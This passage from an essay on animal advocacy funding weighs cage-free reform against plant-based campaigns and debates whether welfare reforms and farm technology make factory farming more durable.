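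Plant-based campaigns could still be the better use of money, because a hen who never exists doesn't suffer at all. On the same illustration, preventing a year in a cage does twice as much good as making it cage-free. The next dollar for cage-free campaigns improves about 10.4 hen-years, so a plant-based campaign would have to prevent about 5.2 per dollar:

$$\frac{10.4 \times 0.25}{0.5} = 5.2 \text{ hen-years}$$

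The world has about as many laying hens as people, so each dollar would have to persuade an average person to give up eggs for about five years. If they gave up chicken meat too, about two and a half years would be enough. If they also avoided farmed fish and shrimp, it would take about seven months, using Rethink Priorities' 2023 weights and assuming these animals are as badly off as caged hens. That is a lot to expect from one dollar of persuasion, since people choose meat-free meals much more often in surveys than in shops. A campaign that changed what schools or hospitals serve might have a better chance.

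Some critics object less to the calculations than to reform's effect on the movement. Alistair Currie, commenting on *EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, says effective altruism has left the animal liberation movement "scared to say its own name". In the same discussion, Laing asked whether any justice movement had ever won without presenting itself as one. Our Hen House's *The Hen Report* (2026) covers a related dispute over campaigns that attack factory farming but never ask people to eat fewer animals. Such campaigns may attract more supporters, but could leave them thinking that better farms are enough.

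### Whether reform makes farming last longer

*Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026), a newsletter essay published in August, is aimed mainly at animal charities that develop technology for farms. Its main example is Frontier Husbandry, a nonprofit hiring people to run a commercial broiler farm. The charity will buy day-old chicks, raise them for six weeks and send them to slaughter, while donors pay for experiments too risky for ordinary farmers. The essay also criticises investment in monitoring software sold to farmers as a way to cut deaths and labour costs.

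Sam Tucker-Davis, who founded Collectively Gary and signed the open letter, proposes that funders ask whether a project makes the animal industries more or less durable, regardless of whether it reduces suffering within them. Tucker-Davis had earlier said that abolition and welfare reform could complement each other.

The durability test gives a good reason to object to software that makes crowded farms more profitable, but much of Bollard's plan may pass it. Cage-free barns and slower-growing chickens raise farmers' costs, and alternative proteins compete with animal products. In a discussion of *Pathways to victory*, a defender of reform suggests that costly welfare rules and better alternatives could together put the industry out of business. The critic agrees this would be significant but doubts that reforms would ever become costly enough. Reform could also prolong farming by making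 people feel better about eating animals, though studies of public attitudes don't support this.

The test also leaves out the animals already on farms, and it works against reforms that companies would adopt willingly. Companies have fallen so far behind on their broiler pledges mainly because of cost. A technology that improved chickens' lives and paid for itself could spread without years of enforcement, but paying for itself would also make it fail the test.

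The deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can stop farms from intensifying. Aaron Boddy, a co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project, has called AI-driven intensification "unavoidable" and hopes the same technology can improve shrimps' lives. Tucker-Davis answers that calling it unavoidable is a judgement about who has power rather than a fact. The share of US hens in cages has fallen sharply in a decade, which gives Tucker-Davis's view some support. But much of that fall came from campaigns for the welfare reforms that the open letter proposes to stop funding.

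The essay also disputes the idea that the movement has more money than it can use, citing a 2024 survey in which 36% of animal organisations ran on less than $100,000 a year. The essay wrongly describes this as most organisations, and a small budget doesn't show that a group would use more money well. But the survey does suggest that funders who worry about running out of projects should look beyond the charities they already know. They could set aside part of the new money for plant-based and grassroots groups and measure the results, which would give both sides better evidence.
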